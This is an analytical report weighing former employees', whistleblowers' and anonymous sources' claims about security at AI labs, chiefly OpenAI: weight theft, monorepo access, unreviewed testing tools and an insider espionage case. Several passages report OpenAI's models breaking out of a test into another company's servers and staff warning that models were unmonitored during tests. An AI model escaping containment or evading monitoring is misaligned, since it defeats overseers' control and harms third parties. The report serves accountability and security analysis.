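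The chapter contains little eyewitness testimony. The closest it comes is a description of people at the labs joking, when someone brings up security, that they will all end up in a bunker. He was more specific with Patel, saying that OpenAI's leaders told him security was their top priority but did not prioritise it when basic measures would have cost a lot of money or required trade-offs. He could have seen that himself. He also wrote that labs keep secrets on commercial online services that are easy to hack, which fits what AsiaOne's sources said about OpenAI's use of GitHub and Slack.

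Other claims go well beyond his own experience. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs have access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or internal barriers, but OpenAI was the only lab he had worked for. In the same chapter he credits Google with decades of investment in security infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with "basically no" controls. He also repeats some hearsay, which he identifies as such, writing that friends told him ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone who worked on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs.

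Aschenbrenner based his claim about Google DeepMind on a public document, the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which had security levels from 0 to 4. He wrote that the company "straight-up" admits to being at level 0, which he described as "only the most banal and basic measures". By his reading, a lab would need about level 1.5 to stop well-resourced criminals or terrorist groups, level 3 to stop a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against a priority effort by the strongest states. He explains in a footnote that he worked out these thresholds from the company's own comparison with RAND's levels.

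Anyone can check that reading, which makes it more useful than his claims about unnamed labs, but it is slightly overstated. Level 0 is the lowest level on a scale that DeepMind created itself, and the lowest level of such a scale can already include passwords and security tests. DeepMind is also a strange lab to criticise on this basis, since he thought it probably had the best security of any lab, and it had told the public more about its weaknesses than he says OpenAI had.

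#### Why he put methods ahead of weights

Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, Saunders's example of what a thief could take, would not help China much without the methods used to build it. He considered the theft of weights a danger for later, when a stolen model might be able to do AI research itself, but he wanted labs to start protecting weights at once because the work would take years. He thought algorithmic secrets were the urgent problem, since labs were then working out the methods for AGI.

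He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. A lab two years ahead would then need a tenth of its rival's computing power, and a lab four years ahead a hundredth. The rate is plausible, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a historical figure of halving every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year. But the advantage reaches a hundredfold only if the rival discovers no better methods of its own in those four years.

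In the interview, Patel said that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, because earlier work makes it the obvious next step. If everyone already knew roughly what the next method would be, he asked, what would a thief copy? Aschenbrenner replied that the basic idea is quick to explain, but that many details matter and are worth stealing. He expected China to work out the engineering of huge training runs without help.

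His historical example is from the Second World War, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and, with nothing to check their result against, turned to heavy water, which proved a dead end. The case shows that secrecy can work when publication would correct a rival's mistake, but it is weaker evidence for secrecy in a field where several rivals are already on the right track.

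He also predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. The longer deadline passed in June 2026. The nearest thing to a test came early and involved reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. He had named it as a likely part of the next breakthrough. OpenAI released o1, a model trained that way to reason through problems, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a description of its training. A leak could explain the speed, but so could the parallel invention Patel described, because o1 had already shown that the approach worked. The prediction is close to impossible to check because a stolen idea and a rediscovered one look much the same from outside.

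#### The cost of slowing down

Aschenbrenner answered the worry about research velocity that Saunders described. He argued that if strict security makes a lab 10% slower, a lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, so none of them does. He called this a tragedy of the commons. If all the American labs adopted strict security, their positions relative to each other would stay the same, and the country would keep most of its lead instead of losing it to theft. This is one of the better arguments in the chapter, and it doesn't depend on anything he saw at OpenAI. It assumes that theft is likely and that the cost stays near 10%, a figure he used only as an illustration.

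His remedies go far beyond what he seems to have wanted from OpenAI in 2023. They include data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and researchers with security clearances working in rooms built for classified material. He thought labs could stop ordinary economic espionage alone but would need the government's help against an all-out Chinese effort. He acknowledged that he had no clearance and could not say exactly what such protection would take, and he referred readers to RAND's study.

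### Which of his claims hold up

OpenAI's files or the board members who received the memo could settle most of the claims about his time there. None of those board members appears to have discussed the memo publicly.

| Claim | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He raised security concerns inside OpenAI | Confirmed | Bourgeois thanked him for them |
| OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was leaking | Confirmed | The Information reported the accusation before he spoke publicly |
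| OpenAI kept sensitive research on commercial online services | Largely confirmed | AsiaOne's sources agree; OpenAI says that it has since restricted access |
| The memo was a major reason for his dismissal | Disputed | OpenAI denies that his concerns led to it, but has not addressed the warning |
| The document he shared contained nothing confidential | Disputed | OpenAI cited one line; outsiders have seen neither the document nor the rules that applied |
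| OpenAI's security was badly inadequate in 2023 | Disputed | OpenAI rejects his description, though the 2026 ratings favour it |
| He received a warning, and someone called his concern racist | Uncheckable | Only his personnel file or a witness could show it |
| A major incident followed the memo by a few weeks | Uncheckable | Nobody has identified it |
| Thousands of people across the labs could reach the top secrets | Uncheckable | He worked at one lab, and labs do not publish such numbers |

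### What he stood to gain

His financial interest in the subject began after the memo. In 2023 he was an employee whose shares had not yet vested, so he had money to lose by annoying OpenAI's leaders and nothing obvious to gain. That is a good reason to think the memo was sincere. But he already believed strongly that AGI was close, and that belief makes any weakness in a lab's security look more alarming.

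By June 2024 he had a grievance, a series of essays to promote and an investment firm to launch. He announced the firm in the same interview, with backing from Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm would bet on AGI arriving before the end of the decade, and he admitted it would not do very well if he was wrong. He also described it as a "brain trust" that would advise important people and speak publicly about AI.

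So he had a reason to persuade people that AGI was near, which the whole security chapter assumes. The chapter is also part of a larger case for building giant computing clusters and power plants in the United States, and he told Patel that AI would raise the value of companies including chipmakers and utilities. He gained much less from convincing anyone that OpenAI's internal messages were easy to steal. His forecasts and calls for a national effort therefore deserve more suspicion than his account of the memo. OpenAI has its own reason to play the memo down, since admitting that it had fired someone over a security warning would discourage other employees from giving one.

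Aschenbrenner also refused equity worth close to a million dollars, which OpenAI offered him if he signed an exit agreement, because he wanted to be free to speak. His refusal is evidence that he meant what he said, but it is weaker evidence if his investors had already committed themselves, since the shares would then have mattered less to him. He did not give a date that would settle this. An agreement that kept him quiet about OpenAI could also have made the essays difficult to publish.

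## Open letters and public statements by departing staff

On 4 June 2024, the day Patel released the Aschenbrenner interview, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that Saunders later attached to his testimony. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous, so Nanda was the only named signatory who still worked at a lab. The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

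### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wanted AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not use contracts, or threats to equity staff had already earned, to stop people criticising it over risks. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would let staff voice them openly, including to the public, provided they protected trade secrets. It would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories thought employees should stay free to go straight to the public until an adequate anonymous route existed.

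The letter may refer to security only once, when it lists "the adequacy of their protective measures" among the things that companies know and the public does not. That phrase could mean the controls around model weights, but it could just as well mean the filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison. The letter names worsening inequality, manipulation, misinformation and losing control of AI systems as dangers, but does not mention theft. It is good evidence that its thirteen signatories thought the labs disclosed too little, but it doesn't help establish whether anyone could have copied a model.

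The thirteen signatories also cannot all be counted as witnesses. Nanda said that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he had signed partly to make clear that the appeal was not just about OpenAI. His note appears in *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Saunders, who also signed, later testified that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4 from the company where he had worked. The letter did not show which of the two had something to report.

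*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, noted how little the signatories had alleged. Its example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise the letter. His one specific complaint in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories alleged so little. Saunders's testimony three months later makes that more plausible, since at least one signatory knew of something much more serious than anything in the letter.

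Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signatories that they were making a serious error. He thought the fourth principle would let safety staff publish confidential material whenever they judged it right, and that such disclosures could be dangerous even when well intended. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without confidential details. He also thought the letter endangered an informal understanding that lab staff could voice worries about AI in public as long as they kept company secrets.

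His objection is particularly strong for security flaws, because a detailed public account of an open flaw helps thieves, while a vague one is impossible to check. The second principle could avoid this problem, because a regulator could examine the flaw without publishing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. A company hotline may get a flaw fixed, but it doesn't provide the route to regulators that the signatories had asked for.

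### Leike and DePue on OpenAI's priorities

Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI a few weeks before the letter. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes posts in which Leike said eight subjects deserved more of OpenAI's effort as it prepared for its next models, listing security first and confidentiality seventh. Leike worried that the company was not on course to get these right, but gave details only on other matters, saying that the Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power for its research and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

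Leike led a team, so he could see what OpenAI's leaders chose to fund, which most of the others discussed here could not. But his posts contain no example of a security failure, and a company can have decent security and still need more of it. Leike may also have been one of the leaders who saw Aschenbrenner's memo. He had managed both Aschenbrenner and Saunders, so three of the best-known warnings about OpenAI's security came from one team.

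Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote more bluntly that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure "even from our greatest national adversaries". Saunders, who left 26 months earlier, had described the same preference for speed over security, so it seems to have outlasted any one project or manager.

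DePue's post was about what "AI leaders" in general want, which is hard to observe even for someone who works for one of them, and it described no flaw or incident. The post is less of an accusation than it first seems, because the word "can't" describes the same trap as Aschenbrenner's tragedy of the commons.

The post may also be out of date already. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of the people who spoke to AsiaOne, which must have slowed its other work somewhat. The move came only weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's servers, so it is too early to tell whether the company's priorities have changed or whether it was reacting to that summer's problems.

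### A former member of Anthropic's security team

Jeffrey Ladish worked on security, while Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Leike and DePue observed it from other jobs. In 2022 he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team, both part-time. Ladish left that year and later became head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies and demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) is the published version of a talk he gave that February.

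Ladish's "informed guess" in 2024 was that most labs stood between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's scale. Almost three years later, the Financial Times's sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. If both ratings are right, the labs improved their security very little while their models became far more valuable. Ladish may instead have been too generous, since he had been out of Anthropic for more than a year and had never worked at most of the labs he was rating.

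Ladish also said that state hackers would be able to steal weights and other crucial intellectual property unless something changed. He expected this had already happened, though he did not claim to have seen it. He argued from thefts elsewhere, including China's theft of 22 million US government personnel records and its copying of plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost the United States more than $50 billion. He also pointed out that leaked American intelligence files name many hacking targets that never appear in public reports, so most state attacks probably go undetected. This is a sensible way to estimate a hidden risk, but it makes the estimate very hard to refute, because a lack of known thefts is what he would predict.

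In the same talk, Ladish gave the most encouraging account from any of these former employees. He said that by February 2024, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people, under a leader with long experience at Google, and that the company planned to double it soon. He called this a huge amount of progress, but noted that he was describing Anthropic from the outside. Headcount also measures effort more than results, and Anthropic had much more to defend in 2024 than in 2022, when it had not yet released a product.

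None of the former employees discussed here called a lab's security adequate. Nanda came closest when he said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. But he was still working at one of them when he said this, he was not talking about security in particular, and an employee can know of a weakness without thinking it worth a public warning.

Ladish thought ordinary commercial incentives might get labs to level 3, and some to level 4, but not to level 5. He guessed that level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Aschenbrenner's example of a 10% slowdown seems small by comparison. If level 5 did cost that much, the American labs would lose ground to foreign competitors that didn't spend a comparable amount, even if all the American labs acted together.

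### An argument that needed no inside knowledge

Miles Brundage was head of policy research at OpenAI, according to CSIS's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he argued in *Why Security Comes First* that protecting AI from theft and tampering was the highest priority in AI policy, more urgent than preventing accidents.

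One of his reasons is that governments cannot control a technology that does not "sit in one place". Another is that future AI systems may be able to do much of the research needed to make their successors safe, but secure chips, guarded data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the gap between one generation of models and the next. He was also pessimistic about labs' incentives, because a lab with lax security might never discover a theft, the public might never hear of it if the lab did, and most of the damage would fall on other people.

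These are good arguments, but someone who had never worked at OpenAI could have made all of them. To describe the actual state of the labs' defences, Brundage cited independent experts, who found that companies were years away from being able to stop well-resourced attacks by countries like China and Russia. His confidentiality obligations may have kept him from saying more, or, as a policy researcher, he may not have seen much of the servers.

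The experts Brundage cited were RAND's researchers, who had drawn heavily on interviews with lab staff. Ladish said that conversations with those researchers had influenced his thinking a lot, and Aschenbrenner used their scale. Counting RAND, Ladish, Brundage and Aschenbrenner as four independent sources would therefore count some of the same opinions more than once.

### Later letters

Lab employees have since signed letters on other subjects. Fortune reported that Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, both signatories of "A Right to Warn", joined other former OpenAI staff and outsiders in a 2025 letter about the company's efforts to escape the control of its nonprofit parent.

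The largest of these letters is "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Most were current employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes their main worries as systems that build their own successors and systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended. That account does not mention model theft, though theft would matter a great deal to any agreed slowdown, because a thief with a copy of the weights would not be bound by it.

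### What each speaker knew and risked

| Speaker | Most specific statement about security | Basis | Visible cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, 2024 | Hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4 | His own work at OpenAI until February 2024 | Risk of prosecution if he lied |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023 memo | OpenAI could not keep foreign actors from its weights or key secrets | His own work at OpenAI | By his account, a formal warning and then his job |
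| "A Right to Warn" signatories, 2024 | Labs know how adequate their protective measures are | Varied, and mostly unstated | Fear of retaliation; six hid their names |
| Leike, 2024 | Security needed more of OpenAI's effort | Ran a research team there | Gave up a senior job, then joined Anthropic the same month |
| Ladish, 2024 | Most labs were between levels 2 and 3 | Anthropic's security team until 2022, then outside knowledge | Little |
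| Brundage, around the end of 2024 | Labs were years from stopping strong states | Outside experts | Little |
| DePue, 2026 | AI leaders put speed ahead of security | His own work at OpenAI until April 2026 | Little, since he had already resigned |

Only Saunders described who could have stolen which model, and how. Brundage and Ladish knew more about security policy than he did, but they mostly assessed the industry as a whole, which gives an investigator no specific claim to check.

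The former employees who gave up the most money to speak freely were not necessarily the best informed about security. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he understood that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would build advanced AI responsibly, and the refusal is not evidence about whether the company's servers were secure.

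In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, wrote to the company's safety oversight groups. They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals would make colleagues afraid to disagree. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, the Associated Press reports. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an evaluation group the company had brought in to investigate the July break-in by its models. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking out and said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

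Neither news report describes a complaint about stolen models, but the case creates a problem for people who make one. Labs protect their algorithmic secrets partly through rules about sensitive information. Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard those secrets more closely, and the company then fired him for allegedly leaking. If labs tighten these rules, as former employees advise, they will also have more grounds for dismissing employees who talk to outsiders.

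## Anonymous accounts collected by reporters and researchers

Employees who fear dismissal can still talk to someone who promises not to name them. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI, collected anonymous accounts for reports in 2024 and 2025. In the autumn of 2026, the New York Times and Reuters each published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on unnamed sources. Most of these sources described exposed code, careless habits or poorly monitored tests, and only one described a way to steal a named lab's model weights.

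### Two flaws at OpenAI

That person spoke to Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) considers how the US government might build and protect an AI system far more capable than people. The brothers interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including intelligence professionals, lab executives and former special forces soldiers, but their passage on OpenAI's weights relies on one former OpenAI researcher.

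The researcher told them he had known of several critical vulnerabilities. One let users do something, redacted in the published version, that could expose the weights of the company's most valuable model. He later learned of another flaw, which red teamers (people who test a company's security by attacking it) had found and recorded in internal documents and on Slack. He thought any employee could have used it to copy weights off OpenAI's servers unnoticed. Security staff and managers heard about both problems, he said, but months passed without a fix, and he did not know whether they were ever fixed.

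His account closely resembles Saunders's testimony of seven months earlier, but adds that an employee could have copied the weights unnoticed and that managers had heard about the flaws. His phrase "any employee" is also closer to Saunders's spoken words to the senators, "hundreds of other employees", than to the "engineers" in Saunders's written testimony.

Even so, it does not confirm the Senate claim, because the researcher may be Saunders telling the same story twice. Saunders had been a researcher at OpenAI, knew of flaws that exposed its best model, and was willing to talk about them. If Gladstone's source was someone else, two people described nearly the same weakness, and Saunders's testimony is much stronger than it looks on its own. In that case, the Harrises could settle the question by saying so, which would hardly identify their source.

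Harris and Harris give no date for either flaw. They write that the two together made it possible to reach the weights and then extract them. But the researcher learned of the flaws at different times, and OpenAI may have fixed one before the other appeared.

The red teamers' finding is the best lead in any of the anonymous accounts. People other than the source discovered the flaw and wrote it down, so OpenAI should have a dated record that a court or congressional committee could request. Keeping that record on Slack was risky, because a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023, and anyone who did so again before the flaw was fixed could have read about it. Harris and Harris argue that since the news had reached them, China's government probably knew too. That doesn't follow, because the researcher chose to talk to them.

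Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect the company's current practices. If OpenAI didn't know which flaws the researcher meant, it had little basis for calling them outdated. It may have assumed that anything a former employee knew must be old. That is a fair point about OpenAI's security in April 2025, but it doesn't settle whether the flaws had existed. The company could hardly have rebutted details that the Harrises had blacked out, but it could have searched its own red-team records for a flaw that exposed weights.

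Perrigo wrote that OpenAI left one of the two flaws open for months. Harris and Harris, who interviewed the researcher themselves, worded the claim to cover both.

### Most of the code in one place

Reuters had more sources on OpenAI than Gladstone did, but they told it less about weights. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which AsiaOne reprinted, cites five people "familiar with the matter", which could mean current staff, former staff or people they had confided in. All five described the warnings to OpenAI's leaders and the wide access to information inside the company. Three described missing security reviews, and two described a recent change of strategy. The account of the warnings seems to be based on what these people told Reuters, not on documents.

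The warnings began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, had already told the New York Times in 2024 that the company started investing in security "years before ChatGPT", a remark reprinted in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Both accounts can be true, since a company can spend money on security while its own staff think the result is poor.

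The five people's most concrete complaint was that anyone with code access could get into even sensitive projects in the "monorepo", the shared repository that held most of OpenAI's code.

Google has kept most of its code in a monorepo for many years, with tighter limits on the most valuable parts. Programmers can find and reuse each other's work, and can change a shared component for everybody at once. Reuters also noted that comparatively open research helps labs recruit people and encourages creative work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). So OpenAI had decent reasons for working this way. But a thief who takes over one employee's account, or bribes one employee, can read far more than that employee needs for their work.

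OpenAI's code was also dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers. AsiaOne reports that AI agents can now sift through that much material. If so, a weakness that employees have long complained about has become more dangerous, even where OpenAI changed nothing.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, such as the weights. Much of this is compatible with what the sources alleged. They had said "most" of the code, and OpenAI's claim about "much" of its most sensitive work allows for some of that work to be in the monorepo. The sources also do not seem to have claimed that the weights were there. Code repositories are meant for small text files, and a frontier model is thousands of times larger than the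 100-megabyte limit that GitHub, which hosts OpenAI's repositories, normally sets for a single file.

The five people and OpenAI disagree mainly about how critical the exposed details were. The five thought that outsiders could learn sensitive things about OpenAI's technology with relative ease, while the company insists that the crucial parts were elsewhere. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without reading the code. The two sides may also be describing different years, because one of the five agrees with OpenAI that it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

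A repository without weights could still help someone steal them. Training code reveals a model's architecture, which a thief needs to run the model, and the code that serves customers may reveal where the weights are stored and which programs can load them.

Outsiders tested part of the Reuters account before Reuters published it. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how researchers at the security startup Hacktron used a bug in OpenAI's community forum to reach the monorepo through employees' accounts in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped without reading any of it.

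This is real corroboration, since the researchers did not depend on any of Reuters' sources. Within days, they found the internal monorepo and reached it through an employee's account. They thought the same accounts might also have given them access to e-mail and Slack, where OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation. They did not look at the code, so they could not tell how sensitive it was. Hacktron sells security work and benefits from a dramatic result, but it would have been foolish to invent a break-in that OpenAI could check against its own logs.

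### Unreviewed tools and unwatched tests

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three of Reuters' sources said that researchers changed the internal tools for testing AI models without regular security reviews. In such a review, someone other than the author checks a change for flaws. OpenAI said that it now reviews these tools regularly, which suggests that it once did not.

This complaint may matter more for the security of model weights than the one about the monorepo. A tool that tests a model has to be able to run it, and some tools may be able to load the weights directly. A researcher in a hurry might widen a permission to get a test working and forget to narrow it again. Such flaws would come and go as people rewrote the tools, which fits Saunders's description of "long periods" of vulnerability. But none of the three is reported to have connected the tools with weights, and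 Radar Digital notes that the accounts do not show that any of these weaknesses led to a leak.

The New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times reprinted, was also about testing. Its main sources were two OpenAI employees who did not have permission to speak publicly. Its reporters also saw e-mails in which the two told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They sent the e-mails before OpenAI's models breached another company in July 2026.

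These e-mails make this the best documented of the anonymous accounts. The employees gave their warning before anything went wrong, so nobody can dismiss it as hindsight. However, the e-mails don't prove the article's claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards, which comes from the employees themselves. The headline's claim that OpenAI ignored them is also a little unfair, because the executives did answer, refusing on the grounds of the release schedule.

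The warning concerned containment, which means keeping a model from acting outside its test. This is a separate problem from theft of weights. A model under test typically sends commands to a separate machine while its weights stay on the servers that run it, so a model that breaks out of the test machine does not take its weights with it. The incident still provides some weak evidence about theft, because data could also leave a test environment that has a route to another company's servers. But the article gives no indication that anybody could have reached the weights from the test environment.

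The New York Times also interviewed independent security researchers. Some of the bugs they found let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations, according to the article's reprint in Business Standard. The researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded their findings. OpenAI now says it acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times. Plumb's article on Hacktron's break-in had come out five days earlier, so some of these researchers may have been from Hacktron, and the two articles may describe some of the same bugs.

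### Insiders at labs that nobody named

Nearly all these accounts concern OpenAI. The exception is Gladstone's earlier inquiry, which it carried out in coordination with the US State Department and published in March 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the Harrises had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading companies, but would not tell the newspaper which lab had which problem. They were reasonably protecting their sources, but as a result nobody can hold a particular lab accountable for the findings, or tell whether the worst habits were common or confined to one company.

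Jeremie Harris gave the example of staff working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. The risk depends on whether those laptops held a model or only displayed work running on a secure server, which is much safer, and the newspaper does not specify. The Harrises had also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. This is more worrying, because at least some of those laptops may have held the models' weights.

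Edouard Harris described a lab security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. That reasoning is bad, since a thief has good reasons to hide what he stole. The evidence is also thin, because the official spoke to an AI worker, an insider passed the conversation on to Gladstone, and Harris then described it to a newspaper.

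Google DeepMind said that it took security seriously and that safety, a separate subject from security, had always been a core element of its work. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department noted that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

Harris and Harris later described the 2024 interviews in much stronger terms, writing that according to lab insiders, foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. This is the most serious allegation in the anonymous accounts, and Harris and Harris offer little to support it. The insider they quote on this point described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. The joke suggests that staff had little faith in their own defences, but it doesn't show that anyone knew of a theft, and most lab employees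 would have had no way to know.

People from the security world told the Harrises about two other thefts. A former senior intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had reached China, where university students could read it. Perrigo reports that the brothers also heard of an attack on a big American technology company's AI data centre in which attackers stole intellectual property. Officials and data centre operators are better placed than researchers to know about such thefts, but neither account mentions weights or includes a date or detail that an outsider could check.

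Gladstone's sources were probably more alarmed than the average lab employee. During one lab tour, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside to urge him to be more ambitious and to recommend that the government nationalise frontier research. People who feel that strongly look for investigators to talk to, while colleagues who think the lab's security is fine have no reason to. The Harrises also had reason to stress the problems, since they were urging the government, which their firm advises, to become far more involved. To their credit, they reported that most American labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024, though not enough to stop Chinese spying.

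### What anonymity buys and what it costs

An anonymous source may still work at the company. Named critics have usually left, so their knowledge becomes outdated, while the two employees who talked to the New York Times could describe e-mails from a few months earlier. Those employees also had reason to stay anonymous. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had not been the source of a leak to the press and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

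When sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how they know something. A person "familiar with the matter" may have run the servers or may have heard about them secondhand. A good reporter finds out which and leaves out the weaker claims, but readers have to trust that this happened. Anonymous sources also risk little by exaggerating. Saunders could have gone to prison for lying to the Senate, and his reputation depends on his claim holding up, but Gladstone's unnamed researcher faces neither risk for his estimate that "any employee" could have copied the weights.

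Anonymous sources tend to leave out dates, teams and project names, which others would need to check their accounts. The missing details also make it easier for a company to avoid a direct answer, as OpenAI did when it told TIME that the claims were unclear but appeared outdated. Documents solve part of this problem. Reporters saw the two employees' e-mails, so OpenAI could not plausibly claim that nobody had warned it.

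Anonymity can also make it hard to tell what a source saw from what they suspect. One former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated it and did not care, because they expected only a mild penalty from the US government. He added that this was only his guess and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. The Harrises printed this caveat in full. Without it, a guess about motives would have looked like inside information. DePue later made a similar point about AI leaders under his own name, so readers could at least look up who he was and when he had left.

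### How many people stand behind the stories

| Investigation | Unnamed sources | Documents behind their claims | What was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's 2024 inquiry, in The Washington Times | Insiders at several labs | None made public | Work done on laptops; models in general |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | One former OpenAI researcher, for the flaws | None made public | OpenAI's weights |
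| New York Times, September 2026, in The Straits Times | Two OpenAI employees | E-mails to executives | Control of models during tests |
| Reuters, November 2026 | Five people familiar with OpenAI | None cited for the warnings | Code, research notes and testing tools |

The absence of weights from the Reuters row is weak evidence against Saunders's claim, or at least against its strongest reading. The five people had complained about OpenAI's security for years, or knew of others who had. If hundreds of employees had known how to steal GPT-4, one of the five would probably have mentioned it. The flaws may have been real but known to few people, or one of the five may have known and kept quiet because of a confidentiality agreement.

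About a dozen unnamed people have told reporters or researchers about weaknesses in OpenAI's security, assuming no one is counted twice. They include Reuters' five sources, the two employees with the e-mails and Gladstone's researcher. Two more people described the 2023 break-in to the New York Times, and two gave the Financial Times its recent ratings, which also covered Anthropic. But the same people may have talked to several reporters, so the total could be as low as five.

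Overlap is most likely among those who remember the early years. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees when ChatGPT came out, few of them would have known about complaints to the board, and reporters tend to call former staff who have talked before. The two e-mail writers were apparently still at the company in September 2026, so overlap is less likely in their case.

Agreement between people from different periods is therefore stronger evidence than the number of sources. Some of Reuters' sources said leaders in 2022 cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The e-mail writers got much the same answer from executives in 2026. Hacktron's researchers got into the monorepo without help from either group.

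## Espionage and theft cases that test the warnings

Saunders, Aschenbrenner and the anonymous sources described what insiders could have taken. Court records describe alleged thefts by three insiders, Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, Linwei Ding at Google and Xuechen Li at xAI. A jury has convicted Ding, but no court has decided whether the accusations against Alfozan and Li are true.

### The recorder behind the television

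OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi national with permanent US residency, as an engineer in July 2025. He had worked at Meta and then at a start-up, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026).

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI estimated that it had been there for about two days. Its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, but cameras had recorded him nearby on several dates.

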